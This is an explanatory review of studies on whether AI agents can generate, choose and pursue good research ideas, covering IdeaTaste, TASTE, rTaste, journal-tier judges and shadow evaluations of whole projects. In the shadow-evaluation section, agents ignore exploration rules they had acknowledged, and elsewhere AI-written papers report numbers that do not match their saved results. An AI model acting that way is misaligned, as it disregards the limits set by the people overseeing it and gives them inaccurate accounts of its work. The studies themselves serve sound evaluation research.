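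For the idea measure, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Software finds the five proposals closest to each human paper, and another model judges, heading by heading, whether any of them substantially matches the paper. Headings that rarely match count for more, so if a share p of the human papers match another human paper under a heading, its weight is −log₂ p. Among human papers on automated research, 19.1% share a problem with a close neighbour and 4.5% share an approach, which gives weights of about 2.4 and 4.5. The final score is the weighted share of the human papers' headings that the proposals match.

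Two human papers rarely agree on everything either, so Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another and used the result as the human level. Here is how Qwen3.8-27B did when its agents received topics:

| Score (%) | Machine learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, human level | 20.84 | 18.75 | 16.38 | 18.51 |
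| Citations, Qwen3.8-27B | 4.89 | 4.21 | 5.59 | 7.17 |
| Ideas, human level | 13.56 | 11.25 | 13.87 | 10.53 |
| Ideas, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.38 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.66 |

In automated research, Qwen reached 39% of the human level on citations and 25% on ideas. In machine learning systems, the largest field, it reached 23% and 10%. Across all models, fields and settings, agents averaged about 26% on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half the human level on either.

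The human level is not an entirely fair target, for two reasons. People who published in August 2026 could read papers from that spring, while the agents' library stopped in December. The human papers also had thousands of others to match, while most groups of agents wrote only 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues checked the second reason by letting two of the models write as many proposals as there were human papers. The models' scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

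Agents matched the problems in human papers more often than the approaches. Given topics in automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problem of 3.35% of human papers but the approach of only 0.44%. This is partly because approaches are more specific, and human papers also match each other less often on them. But DeepSeek still did worse on approaches relative to the human rate, reaching about 10% of it, compared with about 18% for problems. The older Llama 4 Scout did not show this decline and stayed at roughly a third of the human rate in every category.

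One of the human papers is about large models that consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. On a device with little memory, the model must repeatedly fetch experts from slow storage. The human researchers retrained the component that selects experts so that it favoured recently used ones. One proposal from Qwen was much the same. Another would leave the network unchanged and use the subject of the user's request to predict which experts to fetch early. The benchmark counts the second proposal as a miss on approach, although it is a reasonable idea.

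### Whether a missing match is a sign of originality

A proposal that resembles no 2026 paper might be ahead of its field, in which case a low score for matching would count in the model's favour. Some of the results fit this reading. Zhong and colleagues found that DeepSeek's proposals in automated research overlapped less with the literature up to 2025 than the human papers did, so the proposals weren't simply repeating old work. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got the lowest marks from expert reviewers. Agreement with the community is not the same as quality, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that it is.

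To see whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Document | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper with a matching proposal | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
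| Proposal with a matching human paper | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Human paper without a match | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| Proposal without a match | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

Unmatched proposals did worst in all three columns. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of them are weaker directions, and this is the more likely explanation for the average proposal.

The evidence for it is still fairly thin. Unmatched proposals were rated only about one point below matched ones overall, and both trailed the corresponding human papers by 11 points. The gap in expected success was larger, at 7.6 points, but reviewers chose from five probability bands, so it was less than a third of one band. Each group had 48 proposals and the averages have no confidence intervals, so chance could explain much of the gap.

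Although the reviewers were blinded, they identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, and any who think poorly of AI-written research may have marked these down. They also read abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked, which must raise its rating for likelihood of success. Both problems make the proposals look worse next to the human papers. They don't explain why unmatched proposals did worse than matched ones, since reviewers recognised both kinds as AI-generated equally often and neither kind had results to report.

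Experts in the ideation and execution studies overrated a model's ideas, and in principle they could also underrate an unusual one. An idea that breaks with a field's assumptions is especially likely to seem infeasible to people who hold those assumptions. Nobody has carried out the unmatched proposals, so their value is unknown.

Averages can also hide a few excellent ideas. If one unmatched proposal in a hundred were outstanding, a random sample of 48 would contain none 62% of the time (0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62). Si and colleagues point out that one breakthrough may be worth more to science than many safe ideas, but a laboratory would have to pick out the one good proposal in a hundred before it could use it.

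IdeaTaste covers none of the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and it isn't obvious how they would score. The four models released in 2026 reached 14% of the human level on ideas, while the two from 2025 reached 26%. Reviewers, however, generally rated the newer models higher, with ratings ranging from 22.5 for Llama 4 Scout to 46.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, close to the human papers' 49.5. Better general models may well write better proposals without coming any closer to what researchers choose to do.

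### When the ideas are all alike

A model can produce good ideas but few distinct ones. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on a topic for the 2024 study, only about 200 were distinct, even though its instructions listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. Newer models also repeat themselves. IdeaTaste measures how much of each proposal differs from its closest neighbours. The 2026 papers in automated research score 87.5% on this measure, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scored 12.9% when its agents received no direction beyond the name of the field.

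Training a model on the results of its ideas can narrow them further. Si and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for suggesting ways to make training faster. The reward was higher when the resulting network performed better, and zero if the experiment failed to run. Two simple changes to the network or its training made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start and 119 by the end. The average score rose because these changes were easy to implement and so consistently received some reward, but the best score in each batch showed no clear improvement.

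There is also weaker evidence that different models produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' answers to open-ended requests and found an average similarity of 71 to 82%, depending on the pair of models. A later re-evaluation, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), found that for roughly half of the requests, even answers expressing different ideas typically scored above 70% on this kind of measure. Some of the apparent sameness may therefore come from the shared subject. The sameness also varied by subject, with the most common idea making up 68% of answers about time but only 23% of answers about nature.

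*IDEAFix* found that models from different companies converged on similar solutions, mostly digital ones, even when the prompts made individual ideas more novel. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgments by AI, points to plausible causes, including training text drawn from the same parts of the web, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning. But neither *IDEAFix* nor *Artificial Hivemind* was designed to test research proposals. It is fairly certain that a single model repeats its own research ideas, but less certain how much different models would repeat each other's.

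An AI system that repeats the same ideas does little harm to a laboratory that wants one good idea, but the problem is more serious when a whole field consults that system. Suppose 20 groups work on a problem, and each picks a different approach with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 instead consult a system that recommends the same approach to each of them, with a 20% chance of success, and they all follow its advice, they will all fail if the approach is unsound. The field's chance of success is then only 20%. Real groups never choose quite so independently, and a second attempt at the same approach sometimes works where the first one failed. Still, each group in the example doubled its own chance of success by taking the advice, so the system would have done well in a test on individual projects.

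Using similar models to screen the ideas might not help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do.

Human researchers also cluster around popular topics. In automated research, the ten most popular tasks account for 43.5% of the task labels that Zhong and colleagues assigned to the 2026 papers, compared with 94.4% for DeepSeek's agents when they were given no topic. Giving agents different topics makes their ideas much more varied, and raised Gemini's diversity score in automated research from 12.9% to 62.2%. Zhong and colleagues took those topics from the existing literature, weighted toward recent years, so the agents spread out mainly over subjects that people were already studying.

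## Taste: telling which ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in

When a system produces thousands of ideas, a laboratory still has to choose among them, and choosing well before anyone has results takes research taste. Kanke traces the notion to a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who argued that a problem is not important just because solving it would have great consequences. He didn't count antigravity as an important problem because nobody had a way to attack it. Taste in this sense means weighing the value of an answer against the chance of getting one.

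Other researchers use "taste" more broadly, following Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both study the inner workings of neural networks. It then covers the intuitions behind any open-ended research decision with no obvious way to find the right answer, including how to read a strange result and when to give up. Taste in the narrower sense is easier to test separately, since you can show someone several proposals, record which one they choose and compare that choice with how the proposals were later judged.

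Taste differs from creativity because it involves selecting ideas, not producing them. A system can be better at one than the other. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced better ideas than the ones it ranked highest.

Taste also differs from forecasting, which is about what will happen and not about what is worth knowing. You can safely predict that a network trained on shuffled phone numbers will learn nothing useful, and that is a good reason not to train it. If an experiment has probability p of succeeding, its outcome provides on average

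H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is a full bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.29 bits when p is 0.95, so a researcher who always ran the experiments most likely to succeed would learn little from each. A coin toss also provides a full bit, though, and nobody needs to know how it lands. Taste therefore includes a sense of how much the answer matters, which no forecast supplies. Forecasting still helps, because a researcher who can reliably predict a result can skip the experiment and spend the computing time elsewhere, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out.

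### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. One question was why defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. Baig and colleagues added some questions and kept 45. Claude then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering cut each set to three.

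Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the 135 proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each one from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, and these rules left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. The proposal with the higher score matched the first researcher's choice 77% of the time.

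Here is how some of the 19 models did when they had to predict the same choices:

| Judge | Released | Choices matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers (estimate) | | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, yet on this test they judged proposals about as well as chance. Someone who chose either model for its general scores would have had no reason to expect this.

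The differences between models mean much less. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't show that Haiku is better than Opus 5. Even the best score could partly be luck. A judge that guesses has about a 4% chance of matching 60% of the pairs, so if 19 models guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing that well would be 1 − 0.96¹⁹, or roughly a half. This is only a rough guide, because real models make similar mistakes and so their scores aren't independent. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it still got 62% after Baig and colleagues removed the pairs containing the four most common proposals. Haiku's score dropped noticeably without those pairs.

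Some of the errors had identifiable causes, including the order in which the two proposals were presented. Swapping them changed the worst-affected model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to reduce this effect, but a laboratory that asks a model only once would get the full effect.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it came from. The instructions were to ignore this, since all the proposals answered their questions well enough. But the models' explanations relied mainly on it 42% of the time when both proposals came from the same question, compared with 5% when they came from different questions. Fable 5 judged 69% of different-question pairs correctly, but only 31% of same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by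 an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

A third pattern is closer to a difference in taste. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' own preferences closely followed their judgements of importance, but those judgements were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Their judgements of novelty matched the researchers' choices better (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) but had little to do with their own preferences, so the models could apparently recognise novelty and gave it almost no weight.

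### When the experts disagree

The human figure of 77% comes from favourable conditions. The researchers had discussed the proposals, while the models judged alone, and the benchmark kept only pairs on which someone felt sure. Baig and colleagues found that, before the discussions, different researchers' preferences matched just 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion raised agreement to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence, but agreement on the rest stayed near chance. Averaging two researchers' scores didn't help, so the benefit came from the discussion.

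Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. People can clear up such mistakes by talking. Careful reading cannot settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

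Opinions of the same proposal can differ widely, as an informal trial in December 2025 showed. Baig and colleagues used a model to write 40 proposals and entered the two they liked best in a real selection round. The people running the round, who didn't know that a model had written the proposals, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

Disagreement of this kind is common across the sciences. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of peer review that found an average kappa of 0.17. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

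NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has tested how consistently it judges papers by giving two committees the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This rate understates their disagreement about which papers to accept, because most submissions are rejected and it is easy to agree on many of those. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. If both chose at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of them. If they disagree on 25%, then papers that the first committee accepts and the second rejects make up 12.5% of all submissions, which is half of what the first committee accepts.

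This limits what any test based on human preferences can measure. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

For TASTE's 77%, q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match only 87% of the labels, because the other 13% are wrong. A model that picks the better proposal with probability a matches a label with probability

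aq + (1 − a)(1 − q),

so Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to a ≈ 0.64. Now suppose Baig and colleagues had used the preferences from before the discussions, when agreement was 53%. Then q would be about 0.62, and a score of 60% would correspond to a ≈ 0.91. The same score could come from a mediocre judge or an excellent one, depending on how reliable the labels are.

The calculation assumes that a better proposal exists, which is doubtful when people disagree about what makes research valuable. It also assumes that the experts are equally good and make unrelated mistakes. One researcher supplied about 40% of TASTE's labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's labels.

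Filtering the labels makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes the close calls. A laboratory mostly needs help choosing between two proposals when its staff disagree about which is better, and TASTE contains few such pairs.

### Choosing among one's own experiments

Another way around human disagreement is to run all the candidate experiments and look at the results. Kanke did this in October 2026 with rTaste, a study of small experiments in natural language processing. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven papers from August and September, so recent that there was little follow-up work for them to copy.

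For each paper, a model proposed five experiments that needed little compute, once as a single agent and once as a team of several copies of itself. It set a passing threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, using up to 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each. Three models audited the results.

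The auditors and two other model judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those (18% of the total) were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. An experiment counted as non-obvious if at least two of three model reviewers thought that few or none of ten researchers would think of it. The others mostly checked a claim in the paper or took an obvious next step, which can still be useful, since each experiment cost only a few dollars.

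Leading models proposed very different experiments, so, as Kanke notes, choosing a model also means choosing a kind of experiment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proposed 42 experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, while Claude Opus 5.5 proposed ten and Claude Fable 5.1 seven. These counts include unsound experiments. The higher counts may not make the two GPT models better judges of what to study, because the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up more often for the Claude models' experiments.

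The models' rankings were less impressive than their proposals. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was only 3 percentage points more often than for the experiment the model had written down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

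The order in which the models wrote their experiments explains part of this. They ranked the experiment they wrote first at the top 47% of the time, and they tended to write obvious ones first. The first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, and the fifth 35% of the time. The experiments they ranked first also passed their thresholds more often than those they ranked last (47% against 29%), so the models may have been ranking partly by what was likely to work. But a 47% pass rate suggests that they did not pick only experiments that were likely to pass.

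Kanke scored the models' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 70% for something that does happen scores 0.09, and lower is better. The models averaged 0.192, modestly better than the 0.240 that a forecaster would have scored knowing only how often experiments on the other papers had passed. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as well as the copy that had searched the literature and designed the experiments, so doing that work gave no clear advantage in forecasting.

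Models made all of these quality judgments, and two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. The auditors saw the results but still tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, as did other models that ranked the experiments in advance. If models undervalue novelty, as the TASTE results suggest, the tested models and their auditors may share that bias, and some of the 38% would reflect it rather than good judgment. The rankings also had no consequences, because every experiment would run anyway, and a model might rank more carefully if its choice decided what happened. So rTaste provides decent evidence that current models can supply worthwhile small experiments, but very little evidence that a laboratory should let them decide which ones to run.

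### Training a model to judge

General models may judge research ideas poorly because nobody has trained them to do it. Gong and colleagues tried training them on what they call institutional traces, the record of which journals published which work. They first tested existing models on 120 short pitches based on recent management papers. The pitches described the question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The task was to place the journal that published each paper in one of four tiers, ranging from "exceptional" to "limited".

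| Judge | Correct tier (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 |
| Average of eleven leading models, March 2026 | 31.1 |
| Best of the eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8 |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2 |
| The same editors, by majority vote | 41.6 |
| Best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B | 59.2 |

The winning model is small, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and anyone can download it. It was trained on 4,479 other pitches labelled by tier. The version without this training did no better than chance. Forty-eight editors and board members took part, but each pitch received only about three ratings, and the majority vote excludes 31 pitches with tied votes.

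These results make general models look worse than they are, because the task requires knowing a field's cutoffs between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues asked only which of two pitches came from the higher tier, the general models did far better. GPT-5.2 got 78.7% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 got 84.3%, so its lead over the best general model was less than 6 points, compared with 16 on the original task.

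The pairwise test also showed that training on the decision itself helped much more than further gains in general capability. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on a few thousand relevant examples raised its score by 8.3 points. GPT-5.2, a newer and much more capable model, scored only 2.7 points higher than GPT-4.1 had before fine-tuning. General capability had still given both models a fair sense of which ideas a field prefers.

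Specialised training worked in all eight social sciences that Gong and colleagues tried, but much better in some than in others. The best public administration model named the correct tier 55% of the time, and the best psychology model 85.5%. Models trained on management transferred poorly, averaging only 32 to 38% in the other seven fields. A university could not assume that a model trained to assess management research would also be good at assessing sociology.

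Model size still mattered when Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although the two had scored similarly on full pitches. The larger model had evidently learned something less dependent on the wording, so general capability may make specialised judgment more robust even where it cannot replace it.

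Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that training gave a similar advantage in AI research. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, each with a description of the goal. A typical question is which of two methods will better detect attacks in heavy network traffic without raising false alarms. The correct answer is the method with the better benchmark score, so it doesn't depend on expert preference. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a leading general model in 2025.

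The size of the improvement from training is hard to judge. Mule and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy as 30% in one place and about 20% in another. Both are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Some errors were probably inconsistent or unusable answers, which training may have fixed without teaching the model anything about research. The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative, though newer general models might do better.

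Both studies found that models trained to reason first judged less accurately. In Mule and colleagues' tests, the version that explained its choice scored 71.35%, about 6 points below the version that only answered. In Gong and colleagues' management test, a model trained with step-by-step reasoning scored 40.3%, while those trained to give the tier directly scored 55% or more. Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is partly tacit, like recognising a face, so that putting it into words makes it worse. That can't fully explain the results, since Fable 5 did better on TASTE with more reasoning. A laboratory may still have to choose between the most accurate judge and one whose reasons it can examine.

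### Conformity and outcomes

Journal prestige reflects what editors wanted to publish, which may not be the research most worth doing. The same objection applies to TASTE, which rewards agreement with a few researchers, and to IdeaTaste, which rewards proposals that resemble what a field went on to study. A model could do well on all three by learning what is fashionable, and it would lose points for spotting a neglected but excellent idea.

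Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and established approaches, and some of their results are consistent with this. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. They attribute the drop to rising standards, because the model trained on older papers called too many papers exceptional, but changing fashions would also lower its score.

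They argue that their models have learned more than surface cues, since general models have probably read a great deal about which journals are prestigious and still do little better than chance. This argument is weak because knowing that a journal is prestigious does not tell you which topics and phrases are common in its papers, and fine-tuning could teach those patterns. GPT-4.1-nano's collapse on shortened pitches suggests that fine-tuning partly did so, at least for the smaller models.

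A better reply comes from tests that use outcomes. A benchmark score doesn't depend on whether reviewers liked the idea, so Mule and colleagues' model can't have succeeded just by pleasing them. Gong and colleagues report that BrainGPT, a general 7-billion-parameter model trained further on neuroscience literature, predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than neuroscientists did. They also cite work in which ordinary prompted models predicted the results of social science experiments about as well as human forecasters, with a correlation of around 0.85 between prediction and result.

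Jaffe and Sherburn tested such predictions in machine learning. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their TasteVal runs, given each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments. They measured the errors relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change since the last experiment gives an error of 0.61, and chance variation in training and scoring prevents errors below about 0.21. Models have closed half of this gap, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn did not have human experts make the same predictions, so it is unclear how models compare with people.

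The best evidence that general models can have taste of a kind that matters is still Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the human experts in TasteVal. That measurement didn't depend on any judge's opinion, so the lead is hard to explain as conformity. Closely related models did much worse at comparing proposals in TASTE, and one likely reason is that they had to judge proposals nobody had tried, whereas a model in TasteVal can learn from each result. Another likely reason is that a model in TasteVal never has to decide whether its goal is important. The versions tested also differed, since Opus 5.5 came out after TASTE, but TasteVal's older models improved steadily with general capability, while TASTE's show no clear trend.

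Outcome tests have their own bias, because an idea can work without having been worth trying. Someone who picks the method with the higher benchmark score has forecast correctly but may have chosen the less interesting project. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions by originality. Most of the weaker submissions followed an existing recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined published parts in a new way. None contained a truly new component, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the result may reflect what earns a high score on these tasks more than what the models can do.

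Some researchers measure success by citations, a measure that applies to any kind of idea. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. A model that predicts citations well may therefore have learned who is well known, which would bring back the conformity problem.

The most direct test of taste is to carry out both the ideas a judge chose and the ones it rejected, then compare the results. Kanke did this for experiments that took minutes, but nobody has done it for questions that would take a laboratory a year. The evidence on whether models can choose such questions well still comes from comparing their preferences with those of experts, who often disagree with one another. Kanke suggests that the next study should give agents and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own ideas.

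## Judgment during a project: weighing evidence, changing course and stopping

A well-chosen project can still fail if the researcher misreads the first results or gives up too soon. In-project judgment is the part of research judgment that researchers use once work has begun, to weigh evidence, respond to criticism, backtrack from dead ends and decide when to stop. Researchers use taste before they have results, but they need in-project judgment to deal with results as they arrive, many of which are ambiguous, disappointing or wrong.

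Judgment during a project also differs from engineering skill. When a new training method does no better than the old one in its first test, an engineer can rule out a bug. Someone still has to decide whether the method has failed or the test was too small to show an improvement, and then whether to run a larger test, change the method or drop it.

Tests of single decisions reveal little about judgment during a project because later decisions depend on earlier ones. Misreading a result early on affects every later experiment. Researchers therefore give an agent a whole project and grade its output, and the grade depends a good deal on who the grader is.

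### Grading a whole project

An obvious way to test an AI-written paper is to send it to reviewers who don't know that an AI system wrote it. Sakana AI did this in 2025 with The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. It entered three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. But the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and if three papers each have a 70% chance, at least one gets in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97). The result showed that the system could write a paper that reviewers took seriously, which was new, but it is weak evidence of good judgment. The same year, Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of the language conference ACL. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare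 that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

An acceptance under blind review also doesn't show how many other papers were rejected. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. At that price, a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper independently had a 5% chance of acceptance, 50 papers would have a 92% chance of producing at least one acceptance, for about $450. The NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, also showed that conference decisions are inconsistent.

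Reviewers who read only the manuscript can miss serious faults. Zhang and colleagues first scored the papers in their study with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the text. Papers by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025 (5.42). When AI reviewers with access to the code and logs graded the same papers, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. Some of the drop may be because these reviewers were harsher. But Zhang and colleagues also inspected the files by hand and found faults that no reader of the manuscript could have seen, such as reported numbers that did not match the saved results. They concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

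In the shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues, the graders were the original authors, who had spent months on the same question and so knew which approaches were promising and which shortcuts would matter. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead asked scientists to set conditions in advance for a successful paper, and had a language model check each submission against them.

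In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) kept the scoring automatic. They took five papers that leading conferences had selected for talks or special attention, removed each paper's proposed method, and left the datasets, scoring code and rival methods in place. The agent has to form its own hypotheses and try to beat strong human baselines across 39 smaller tasks. It still has to decide when to abandon a hypothesis, but it can always consult a score to see whether it is making progress.

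| Grader | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind peer reviewers | The AI Scientist | They judge the paper as they would a human one | Developers can hide rejections, and reviewers rarely check the code |
| Authors of the original study | Kirgis and colleagues | They know the question in depth | They can grade few papers and know that an AI wrote them |
| A model applying scientists' conditions | Lee and colleagues | It can check many papers along with their code and logs | It may misjudge, and a checklist leaves things out |
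| A fixed metric | Garikaparthi and colleagues | It gives cheap, repeatable scores | Someone else has already defined success |

### One project from start to finish

Besides the TabPFN project, Kirgis and colleagues ran a shadow evaluation on the personas of language models, or stable patterns in how a model behaves. Developers can change a persona by altering a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the temporary values it computes while running). Researchers including David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute had studied whether a persona breaks down into separate, measurable traits that can be controlled through the weights. The agent, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a way to shift traits, show whether they combine independently, and test whether they affect behaviour the agent had not trained for.

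The run went as follows:

- **Hours 0 to 5.** The agent planned about 42 hours of exploration, with three methods to try. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two.
- **By hour 10.** It gave up its most ambitious goal, which was to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, because an early test found no effect.
- **The days after that.** It put its computing time into confirming the negative finding on larger models. An AI reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer wanted. In one of them it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.
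- **Towards hour 120, the original deadline.** The agent reported that the paper was complete, although its own review put it below a weak accept. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another 24 hours.
- **The extra day.** It spent nine hours testing a new method on three graphics processors. The method clearly failed, and the agent recorded the failure and finished. It had used just over a third of its budget for model calls.

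Africa gave the paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject". He saw no principled reason for the agent's choice of five traits to study (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). He also thought the paper's main measure might be circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted how many words typical of that trait the model produced. He gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality, and found it interesting that a model could pick up the style of harmful answers without giving harmful answers more broadly.

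Some of the agent's decisions were good. It made the comparison fair by giving the rival method an equal budget, and it reported the result even though the result ruined the paper. It then failed to go back to the two methods it had ignored on the first day, even though it had most of its money left. Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...".

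Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing anything. A subagent (a helper the main agent starts for a particular job) could waive this rule by rating the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. They also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review.

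### Weak tests and strong conclusions

The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never revised its approach in the remaining 100 or so hours. Like the personas agent, it relied on small tests. Whether a failed test justifies dropping an idea depends on the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect.

Take an idea with a 30% chance of being right, and a test with a power of 30% that also gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the test comes back negative, the chance that the idea is right is still

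(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24.

With a power of 90%, the same negative result would lower the chance to about 4%. If there are six such ideas and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is initially 88%. If a weak test of each idea comes back negative, that chance is still 81%, but if the tests are strong, it falls to 23%. These numbers are invented, and real cases are less stark because ideas about a single question tend to succeed or fail together. Still, someone who drops six ideas after six weak tests has learned very little about any of them.

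The agents also started with their most ambitious idea each time. Rejecting ideas too quickly therefore left them with their least interesting ones.

In the TabPFN project, the individual test results may well have been right. Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried do not work, but he objected to the agent's conclusion that no other signals work either. The agent also recommended a detector that looked good mainly on artificial data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on shifts the agent had created and 0.60 on real ones.

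Good researchers also know which further experiments a claim needs before anyone should believe it. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested this by hiding every finding except the main one in four AI safety papers and giving seven models up to 64 guesses at the missing experiments. GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 8.8 out of 12 on one paper, but all the models together recovered only 2 out of 7 on another. The newer Claude Fable 5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers, although the margins of error were wide.

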